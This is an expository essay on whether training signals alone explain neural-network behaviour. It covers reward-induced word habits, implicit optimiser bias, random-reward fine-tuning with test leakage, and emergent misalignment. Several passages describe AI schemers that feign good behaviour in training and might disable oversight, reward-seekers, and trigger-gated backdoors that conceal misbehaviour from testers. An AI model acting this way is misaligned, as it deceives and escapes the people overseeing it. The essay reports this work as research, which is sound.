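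In a better experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, continue nearly 10,000 half-abstracts. Use of the verb "underscore" rose 29-fold, from 4.3 to 124.9 per million words. They then generated pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the favoured words and one with few, and showed them to people in countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. In 4,039 usable ratings, people chose the version with more of them 52.4 per cent of the time.

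Training can amplify a preference this slight. Suppose that a model starts out equally likely to write two versions of a text, and that raters prefer the first with probability $p$. In the standard mathematics of preference training, the fully trained model writes the first version more often than the second by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting behaviour. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a preference of 52.4 per cent gives a factor of about 2.6. That is well short of 29, though three rounds of such training would give about 18.

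So feedback probably contributed, but the measured preference may not account for the whole increase. The two Llamas also differed in other parts of their fine-tuning, and the preference reversed in pairs where the wordier version included "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most. Juzek and Ward concluded only that human feedback is at least partly responsible.

People often blame training for a verbal habit without making even this comparison. Epanorthosis is a figure of speech in which a writer emphatically corrects a statement, as in "Not a setback. A beginning." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says models probably overuse it because of marketing prose in the training data and, above all, human feedback. But its measurements compare fine-tuned models only with people, and the paper acknowledges that they cannot settle the cause.

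OpenAI could investigate more directly because it had access to its own rewards. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. Much of it came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses.

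The instructions alone might have caused this, so OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the words. This nearly meets the Victorian standard for a true cause, because the reward existed, it favoured the words, and the habit was concentrated in the condition where OpenAI had applied the reward.

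The reward does not fully explain how the habit spread. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with them. In the other answers, the habit resembles a correlated trait, and its spread depends on how the network generalises from one situation to another. OpenAI also found goblins in the examples it used for later fine-tuning, some of which earlier models had probably written, so later training may have rewarded the habit directly. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later decline could not show how much each change had contributed.

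### Selection with room for prior tendencies

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, tried to work out in general what training selects for. They consider "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will gain influence, they graph the consequences of an AI's actions and trace which of them affect the pattern's own influence.

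Their example is an AI that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model. If some of the tests are wrong, an AI that wants only to write correct code will get less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests and pleases the second model. The motive that the developers intended is therefore not the one that training favours most. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of AI that could do as well as possible:

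- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power or paperclips, and behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it.
- A kludge has many narrow motives, each of which earns reward in its own setting.

All three could behave identically during training, but in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stresses that they could behave very differently afterwards, when a schemer might disable human oversight and a kludge might keep the same habits.

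Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian updating. In that comparison, the odds between two motives $A$ and $B$ after training are

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{selected})}{P(B\mid\text{selected})} = \frac{P(\text{selected}\mid A)}{P(\text{selected}\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both motives earn the same reward, the first ratio on the right is 1, so selection leaves the odds unchanged. The outcome then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything other than selection on behaviour that makes a motive more or less likely. These include habits from pretraining, a possible bias towards simple motives, and limits on how much reasoning a network can do in one pass.

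Priors can also outweigh differences in reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models probably finish training without exploiting flaws in their reward because they never happened to try. They call selection a "crucial but not overriding factor". They also accept that early accidents of training may shape everything that follows, in which case their account would not help much. Their position is much closer to Darwin's view that selection is the "main but not the exclusive means" than to Wallace's view.

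### Shaped by reward, but wanting something else

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the fact that reward produced a behaviour does not show that the system wants reward. Turner imagined a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are probably about recognising and picking up rubbish. It strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the robot was already having them and acting on them.

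Turner also considered the reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants without making that what they care about most.

The argument shows that a system's motive cannot be inferred simply from its reward, but it does not show that reward-seekers are unlikely. Mallen and Shlegeris still count them among the possible outcomes. One respondent to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argued that Turner's thesis fails even for the type of training Turner had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which a trained network learns as it runs. Such a network might learn to look for whatever is currently earning reward.

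Turner's argument is compatible with the training-signal view, since it depends on the idea that reward builds the system's habits, but it limits what anyone can predict from the signal. We can know that the robot earned reward for binning rubbish and still be unable to predict what it will do if someone offers it the reward button. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which someone credibly offers an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, an offer that a reward-seeker would accept.

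### Whether the view can fail

A more general objection is that an explanation from the training signal can fit any behaviour and so predicts nothing. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, made a similar criticism of neuroscientists who explain features of the brain as efficient solutions to some problem. They count it as a success when a feature suits a known goal, and can otherwise say that nobody has thought of the right goal yet. Kim added that historical explanations have the same fault, since one can attribute any feature to some earlier event. The objection therefore also applies to a pluralist who attributes every odd habit of a model to its random seed.

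The behavioral selection model is open to the objection in one respect. Mallen and Shlegeris admit in a footnote that their definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, because one can always say an AI wanted to do exactly what it did. They find this convenient because it lets them treat goals and mere habits in the same way. But it means their predictions have to come from the graph and from assumptions about the priors.

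The objection is weaker when researchers can specify the signal before they look at the behaviour. McCoy and colleagues knew that GPT-4 had learned by predicting words, and they could have found that its accuracy on ciphers did not depend on the message. OpenAI could compute the Nerdy reward for answers with and without goblins, and could have found no difference. Outsiders who study a commercial chatbot usually cannot specify the signal in advance, because they have not seen the ratings or the data. If they search for a cause and fail, a defender can always say that something in trillions of words of text must have favoured the habit, much as Wallace could always suggest another use for a cave salamander's pallor. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name a particular signal and say what would happen without it. For instance, if a model improved just as much with random rewards,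 rewarding correct answers could not have caused the improvement.

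## The case that other causes shape trained behaviour

Defenders of the several-causes view can keep the training signal fixed, change something else and see whether the finished system behaves differently. If it does, the signal alone cannot explain the difference.

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination when several hypotheses fit the evidence. Similarly, several networks can fit the same training data, as in the example of the two-weight network whose inputs were always equal.

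### One training example, three answers

Suppose we train a model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on a single example, the input $(1, 2)$ with a desired output of 1. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fits this example exactly.

For a squared error, the gradient always points along the input $(1, 2)$, so gradient descent moves $w_2$ twice as far as $w_1$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the weights reach the line at $(0.2, 0.4)$. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each part of the gradient moves both weights by the same amount, so from the same start it reaches $(1/3, 1/3)$, provided its steps shrink towards the end. Adam, a widely used optimiser, behaves much like this in its first steps. If gradient descent starts at $(1, 0)$ instead, the loss is already zero and the weights never move.

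| Training | Final weights | Output on (1, 2) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sign of the gradient only, from (0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the data perfectly but give different outputs for the new input. How much this matters depends on how often real training sets leave the output for a new input undetermined.

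Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained image classifiers of the same design on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. All three networks fitted the 600 images in the smallest set, but the two trained on more data were much better at recognising new digits. Training on the 600 images alone never produced a network as good as those two, even though both were compatible with the same 600 images.

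To find out why, Fan and colleagues moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the loss on the small set rose above a threshold. The network trained on the small set had the most room to move, which suggests that training tends to end in regions where the weights can change considerably before the loss passes that threshold. The experiment also partly supports the training-signal view, because more data ruled out the worse networks.

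### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy to illustrate the difference between selection *of* and selection *for*. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they reach the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because size is what lets them through.

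In the two-weight model, training selects for an output of 1 on $(1, 2)$. The run that used only signs also produced a model that outputs 0.33 on $(1, 0)$, although training did not select for that output. The same difficulty arises for motives. Turner's robot earned reward for reaching a goal that was also the only red object nearby, so the reward did not distinguish between seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

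Wallace would have called the output of 0.33 a correlated trait. In Sober's toy, every ball of the smallest size is green, so we can infer a ball's colour from its size. In the model, however, an output of 1 on $(1, 2)$ is compatible with any output on $(1, 0)$. The first output determines the second only once we fix the optimiser and the starting weights. These play the part that the laws of growth played in Victorian biology, and an explanation of the output of 0.33 has to mention them.

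### How the step size changes the path

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a formula for one implicit bias. Imagine that the weights slide downhill continuously, always in the steepest direction. Gradient descent only approximates this slide. It takes a straight step in the direction that was steepest when the step began, and so it leaves the curved path. If the slide lasts for a time $\eta$, equal to the step size, it takes the weights from $\theta_0$ to

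$$\theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,H\,\nabla L + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how the gradient changes from place to place. A step of gradient descent contains only the first two terms. Barrett and Dherin showed that it lies much closer to a continuous slide down a modified loss:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

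The gradient of $\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla L$. Over a time $\eta$, the added term therefore shifts the weights by $-\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$, which cancels the part that gradient descent leaves out. The remaining error in each step is of order $\eta^3$ instead of $\eta^2$. Gradient descent thus behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty for steepness that grows with the step size.

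The result holds under three conditions:

- The loss must be smooth near the current weights. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that the method assumes an analytic function, one that a power series can represent. Many common networks have kinks where this is false.
- The steps must be small enough. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the exact limit for a real network, but their experiments suggested that the usual step sizes mostly fall within it.
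- Each step must use the whole training set. When training uses small batches, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a similar penalty on the gradient of each batch's own loss.

The formula also applies only to plain gradient descent. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term for Adam uses a different measure of the gradient's size and typically works against reducing that measure.

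The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a perfect solution remains perfect. The penalty can still change which perfect solution the weights reach. It does not do so in the example with the input $(1, 2)$, because the gradient always points the same way and the path is straight.

Barrett and Dherin used a model whose training path is curved. Its output is $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the only training example has input 1 and desired output 1, any weights with $ab = 1$ fit it exactly. When training starts at $(3, 0)$, tiny steps end at about $(3.02, 0.33)$, while steps of size 0.2 end at about $(2.87, 0.35)$, where the loss is slightly flatter. But only the product of the weights affects the output, so the two finished models behave identically on every input.

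The evidence that the penalty affects behaviour comes from their image classifiers. Larger steps led to higher accuracy on new images and to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the weights affect the loss less. The step size might have affected accuracy in some other way, so they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, and this raised accuracy too.

### Guessing the weights

Pluralists in biology agreed that other causes acted alongside selection but argued over which of them mattered most. Researchers who study implicit bias similarly disagree about whether the optimiser or the architecture matters more. Large networks can fit their training data in ways that fail badly on new inputs, and many researchers thought that gradient descent steered networks away from these solutions.

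In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this without gradient descent in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. In their "guess and check" procedure, a program draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. They used a network with more than 10,000 weights and 2 to 32 images of two kinds, such as two different digits. Larger sets were out of reach because guessing every label correctly quickly becomes unlikely as images are added. Tossing a coin for each label gets 16 images right about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 right about once in four billion.

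The guessed networks classified new images about as accurately as networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of data at each step. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that also do well on new inputs fill much more of the space than those that don't. Almost any method of finding a fit will therefore probably find a good one. If this is right, the networks' success on new inputs is due mostly to their architecture.

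The slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, acknowledge that gradient descent does much better unless one compares only networks with similar losses. *Neural Redshift* (2024) also disputes the title, arguing that the bias comes from the architecture rather than the loss landscape. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. On this account, ordinary architectures with random weights mostly compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data usually fits new data as well.

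Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent with weights drawn from between −1 and 1, which is unusually large for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, gradient descent reached an average accuracy of 83.6 per cent on new images, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. With starting weights on the usual scale, it reached 96.3 per cent. The scale didn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change the answer these networks give.

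Peleg and Hein then varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks did better when gradient descent trained them but not when a program guessed their weights, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse with guessed weights and no better with gradient descent, so they attributed the harm of depth to the architecture. They did not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

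These figures suggest that both causes matter. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of new images right, so the architecture and 16 training images accounted for most of the accuracy without gradient descent. Gradient descent added 13.5 points with the usual starting weights but less than one point with large ones. The optimiser's contribution therefore depends on the starting weights, which are themselves one of the supplementary causes.

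*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, which is to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple pattern from a few measurements, using several matrices of weights multiplied together. Guessing here means trying random weights until a set fits the measurements. As the matrices get wider, guessing gets worse, until it does no better than random weights that were never checked against the measurements. As the number of matrices grows, guessing improves towards perfection. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments. So good results provably require something better than guessing in some cases but not in others.

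These studies used tiny datasets or simplified problems. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noted that another group had found support for the hypothesis with much more data, and suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, and trained them to sort images into ten classes. Blind guessing would have taken far too long with hundreds of images. They therefore used a method from physics in which a random walk through the possible weights estimates how many settings reach each level of accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of their basic network on new MNIST digits, with gradient descent on the whole training set:

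| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent's lead was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures and both datasets they tried, although it sometimes rose slightly between 300 and 600. They concluded that the two biases are complementary and that the architecture becomes relatively more important as the amount of data grows.

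That conclusion depends partly on measuring gradient descent's lead in percentage points, which tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. By error count, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the other dataset, pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The architecture's growing importance is therefore clearer for clothing than for digits.

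Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, gave the volume hypothesis firmer theoretical support. They considered a network drawn at random from all those of a given size that fit the data, with ordinary continuous weights between fixed limits. Suppose that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, can represent the true pattern. They proved that a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ will then probably go wrong on a fraction of new inputs no larger than about

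$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Doubling the width $W$ roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the examples needed for the same guarantee. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, because many of its spare weights can take almost any value. Networks that fit the data but fail elsewhere need more exact settings and fill less of the space.

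The theorem shows that a network can do well on new inputs even if the method of choosing its weights has no preference for simple solutions. It does not show that random networks do as well as trained ones, since it only limits how badly random networks can do. It also does not support crediting the training signal alone, because the favourable volumes come from the architecture.

### Equal loss, different abilities

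For language models, the question is whether two models that predict text equally well also have the same abilities. No model can predict text perfectly, because several next words are often possible. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, built artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest achievable loss. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to this limit, then measured how well a simple classifier could read facts about a sentence's structure from each model's internal representations.

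Two models with the same architecture and 235 million weights had nearly the same loss, 3.204 and 3.206, where the minimum was 3.196. But the classifier was right 89.9 per cent of the time with the first and 83.1 per cent with the second. Liu and colleagues also considered a look-up table that gives exactly the right probabilities and so has the minimum loss. The classifier's accuracy with it was only 71.2 per cent.

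The comparison between the two trained models is weaker evidence for implicit bias than it looks, because Liu and colleagues trained the worse model with an extra objective designed to damage its later performance. The two models therefore also differed in their training signal. The result shows that equal pretraining loss does not guarantee equal ability, but not that ordinary optimisers produce such differences.

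Their other comparisons don't have this problem. When they kept training a model after its loss had levelled off, the classifier continued to improve. Larger models also beat smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on three artificial datasets.

Liu and colleagues proposed a mechanism that could explain the late improvement. Even at the lowest possible loss, each small batch of text differs from the average, so the weights keep changing slightly. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the loss, this noise slowly moves the weights among equally good solutions towards flatter ones. The flatter models in their experiments also gave the classifier better representations. However, they could not test this on large amounts of real text, because training a model on that much text until its loss stopped improving was too expensive.

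### What optimisers can change

Engineers usually choose an optimiser for its speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that they should also choose it for the kind of solution it produces. In their account, the architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

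Their main example is forgetting. A network that learns a second task often loses its ability to do the first. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, whereas another optimiser, Shampoo, also partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for others. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

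In a related test they used three versions of MNIST, each with its pixels rearranged differently. The optimisers started from identical weights, and Shampoo again gave the best final average accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues compare these very small experiments to thought experiments. But the data, loss and architecture were the same for every optimiser, as were the starting weights in the second test, so the results are good evidence that an optimiser can affect more than the speed of training.

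The reason for the difference is less certain. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that Shampoo leads to more compact representations, which use fewer independent directions and so leave more room for later tasks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports the opposite association. It compares networks that had learned a problem in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, either through sampling by a method from physics or through training with AdamW, a close relative of Adam. After both kinds had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95 per cent of the original problems right and the AdamW networks about 75 per cent, even though the sampled networks had less compact representations. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but compactness cannot be the whole explanation.

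Pascanu and colleagues also consider the objection that changing the architecture can do whatever changing the optimiser can. In the example with the input $(1, 2)$, suppose that the model stores two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and uses their squares as its weights, so that $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$. If both stored numbers start at 0.01, gradient descent on them in small steps leads to weights of about $(0.007, 0.496)$, and the output on $(1, 0)$ is about 0.007. This fourth answer seems to come from the architecture. But the original architecture gives the same result if both weights start at 0.0001 and the optimiser multiplies each weight's step by the weight's current size.

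Pascanu and colleagues accept this objection but reply that changing the optimiser is sometimes easier, for instance when someone else has already trained the model. For the dispute about causes, the objection means that there may be no unique way to divide the credit between architecture and optimiser. The answer of 0.007 depends on a tendency for small weights to stay small, which an engineer can build into either one.

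### Conditions or causes?

A defender of the training signal can accept all these results and still deny that the optimiser, the architecture and the starting weights are rival causes. Perhaps the optimiser is only a condition that affects how the training signal acts, as heredity was for natural selection in Romanes's view.

The implicit penalty in gradient descent fits this description well. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that when gradient descent uses the whole training set, its step is exactly $-\eta\,\nabla L$. The penalty appears only when we compare that step with an ideal continuous descent, so it describes the effect of taking finite steps and is not a second force on the weights.

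The reply is right about what moved the weights, but it does not explain why a model outputs 0.2 rather than 0.33 on a new input. Two runs with the same data, loss, architecture and starting weights gave those two answers, so only the optimiser can explain the difference. An explanation that leaves out the optimiser is incomplete, even if the optimiser is called a condition. Likewise, if two runs share an optimiser and differ in their data, the data explains the difference.

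The comparison with heredity is also misleading. All species have heredity, so Wallace did not need to mention it to explain why one antelope has a white flank and another a white rump. But engineers can choose between optimisers, and training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models.

The reply fails completely for the run that started at $(1, 0)$. The signal never changed anything in that run, so the starting weights cannot have been a condition of the signal's action. The finished model outputs 1 on the new input only because it did so before training began.

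The reply is more persuasive when the conditions make little practical difference. Betker thought, from experience with image generators, that every reasonable optimiser and architecture led to the same behaviour. If so, there would be little point in mentioning them. Much of the evidence against Betker's view comes from small networks, and some comes from methods that engineers would not use to build a product, such as guessing the weights. These experiments measured accuracy and forgetting, and did not test whether a different optimiser would make a large chatbot more or less inclined to flatter.

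A cause that hardly ever varies is also easy to overlook. For years nearly all large language models were transformers trained with some version of Adam. Anyone who compared them would have traced most of their differences to data, fine-tuning and size, even if the shared architecture and optimiser caused much of what the models had in common.

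## What rewards explain in fine-tuned language models

Most of the experiments on optimisers and starting weights used small networks. Fine-tuning allows a similar test on language models with billions of weights, because researchers choose the rewards or examples themselves.

### Random rewards and better mathematics

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, of which it solved 49.4 per cent before the fine-tuning. They then compared five kinds of reward:

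| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | The most common of 64 answers from the original model | 27.1 |
| Wrong | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them can still reinforce mostly sound reasoning. But rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about the answer, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

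The same random rewards did little to help other families of models. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, clearly improved only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models gained little from random ones or got worse. The starting model therefore mattered, but this does not explain how a random reward could improve any model.

The training method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. It then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

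$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more probable if its $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. When coin tosses decide the rewards, a correct answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised ones are correct too.

This resembles genetic drift, with chance deciding which answers spread. Suppose a model uses a good method in 65 per cent of its answers, and chance alone moves this share until it reaches 0 or 100 per cent. The good method would take over in 65 per cent of runs and vanish in the rest, so the average share would not change. Drift can explain a lucky run, but a gain that recurs in most runs needs a cause that pushes in one direction.

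Shao and colleagues proposed that this cause was clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding further increases in the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once an update has multiplied it by about 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.85 never does, because its limit would be 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

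Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Of those answers, 60.9 per cent were correct, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent. Making the original model begin every answer by announcing that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

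The Python habit probably explains only part of the gain. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, the rise in code use to 95.6 per cent would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4 to about 59.5 per cent, or about ten of the 21.4 points gained. Shao and colleagues presented the habit as a case study and mentioned that training could also strengthen a second habit, writing without repetition.

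Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with random rewards, the same Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of the text. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

The calculation is weaker evidence against Shao and colleagues than it looks. Under random rewards, the larger part of the update pushes in random directions, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. A steady push one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about $17^2$, or roughly 290, steps, and the original runs lasted 300. The runs without clipping are better evidence, although Shao and colleagues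 had also tried such runs and found them erratic.

Chen and colleagues think that strong models benefit more from random rewards. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, random rewards on average lose

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the push towards correct answers that accurate rewards would give. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the accurate push is itself exactly $n(G-n)/G$, so on average random rewards lose all of it. The related formula for the variance explains why strong models fluctuate less during such training, but neither formula explains why they improve.

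### Leaked test questions

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them from the incomplete text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

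Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and inverting the correct reward quickly ruined performance. These results are good evidence that random rewards do not generally teach mathematics, but weaker evidence that leaked questions caused the whole gain on MATH-500, since a Python habit might help less with long sums than with other problems. The correct reward also gave partial credit for near misses, so it carried more information than the yes-or-no reward in the original experiment.

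Part of the gain may reflect tests that understated the original model's ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much worse when they put the problems into its official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement was adaptation to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones. In quite a few cases, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original did when tested properly.

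In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memory inside the model. As training on wrong rewards went on, Qwen assigned higher probability to the answers of leaked problems but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons there, they could raise or lower Qwen's accuracy on leaked tests.

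This is strong evidence that Qwen recalled some of its answers. But recall of exact answers doesn't fully explain its accuracy, because Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. It may have recalled methods as well as answers.

Chen and colleagues reject leakage as the main explanation because a Llama model also improved under random rewards, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent in 100 steps, before its training became unstable. But they acknowledge that its base model and the model that had taught it both showed signs of exposure to the test. They also found that a smaller Qwen model gained less, although its training data may have included the same leaked questions, so leaked questions are not sufficient for a large gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different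 prompts, models and clipping.

### The same rewards for two learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked questions by generating new arithmetic problems. They compared two saved copies of one OLMo model. The earlier copy came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on a further five billion pieces of text from a more selective collection. One copy wrote answers, coin tosses decided the rewards, and both copies then trained on exactly the same answers and rewards. The table gives the average gain in points over 16 runs:

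| Author of the answers | Earlier copy's gain | Later copy's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The signal was identical within each row, so the difference must come from the two copies' starting weights. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a fine-tuning signal does not determine its effect by itself. It also shows that the quality of the rewarded answers, which Chen and colleagues emphasised, cannot be the only cause.

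The gains varied widely from run to run. When the later copy trained on the earlier copy's answers, its best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but identifying it requires checking the answers, and random rewards were meant to exclude that information. They also gave random rewards to twelve copies from the later stage of training. The average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points for only three of the copies. Chance evidently played a large part in these results.

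Correct rewards given at the end of pretraining raised the model's accuracy from 2.5 per cent by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. But correct rewards added only 0.4 points to a copy from very early in pretraining. The reward explains the first difference and pretraining explains the second, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the problems with random pieces of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The instruction contained no mathematics, but it seems to have prompted behaviour the model had already learned, which random rewards could then strengthen.

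### Insecure code and general malice

An instruction can also change what a model learns from bad examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the model to do these things.

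Betley and colleagues also trained models on comparison sets. Neither secure code nor insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless reason, such as a class on computer security, made the models misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem.

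The comparisons show that the fine-tuning data caused the misbehaviour, which supports the training-signal view. A defender of this view can add that the user's request is part of the data. The loss measures how probable the model makes an answer given the request, so changing the request changes the signal even if the code stays the same.

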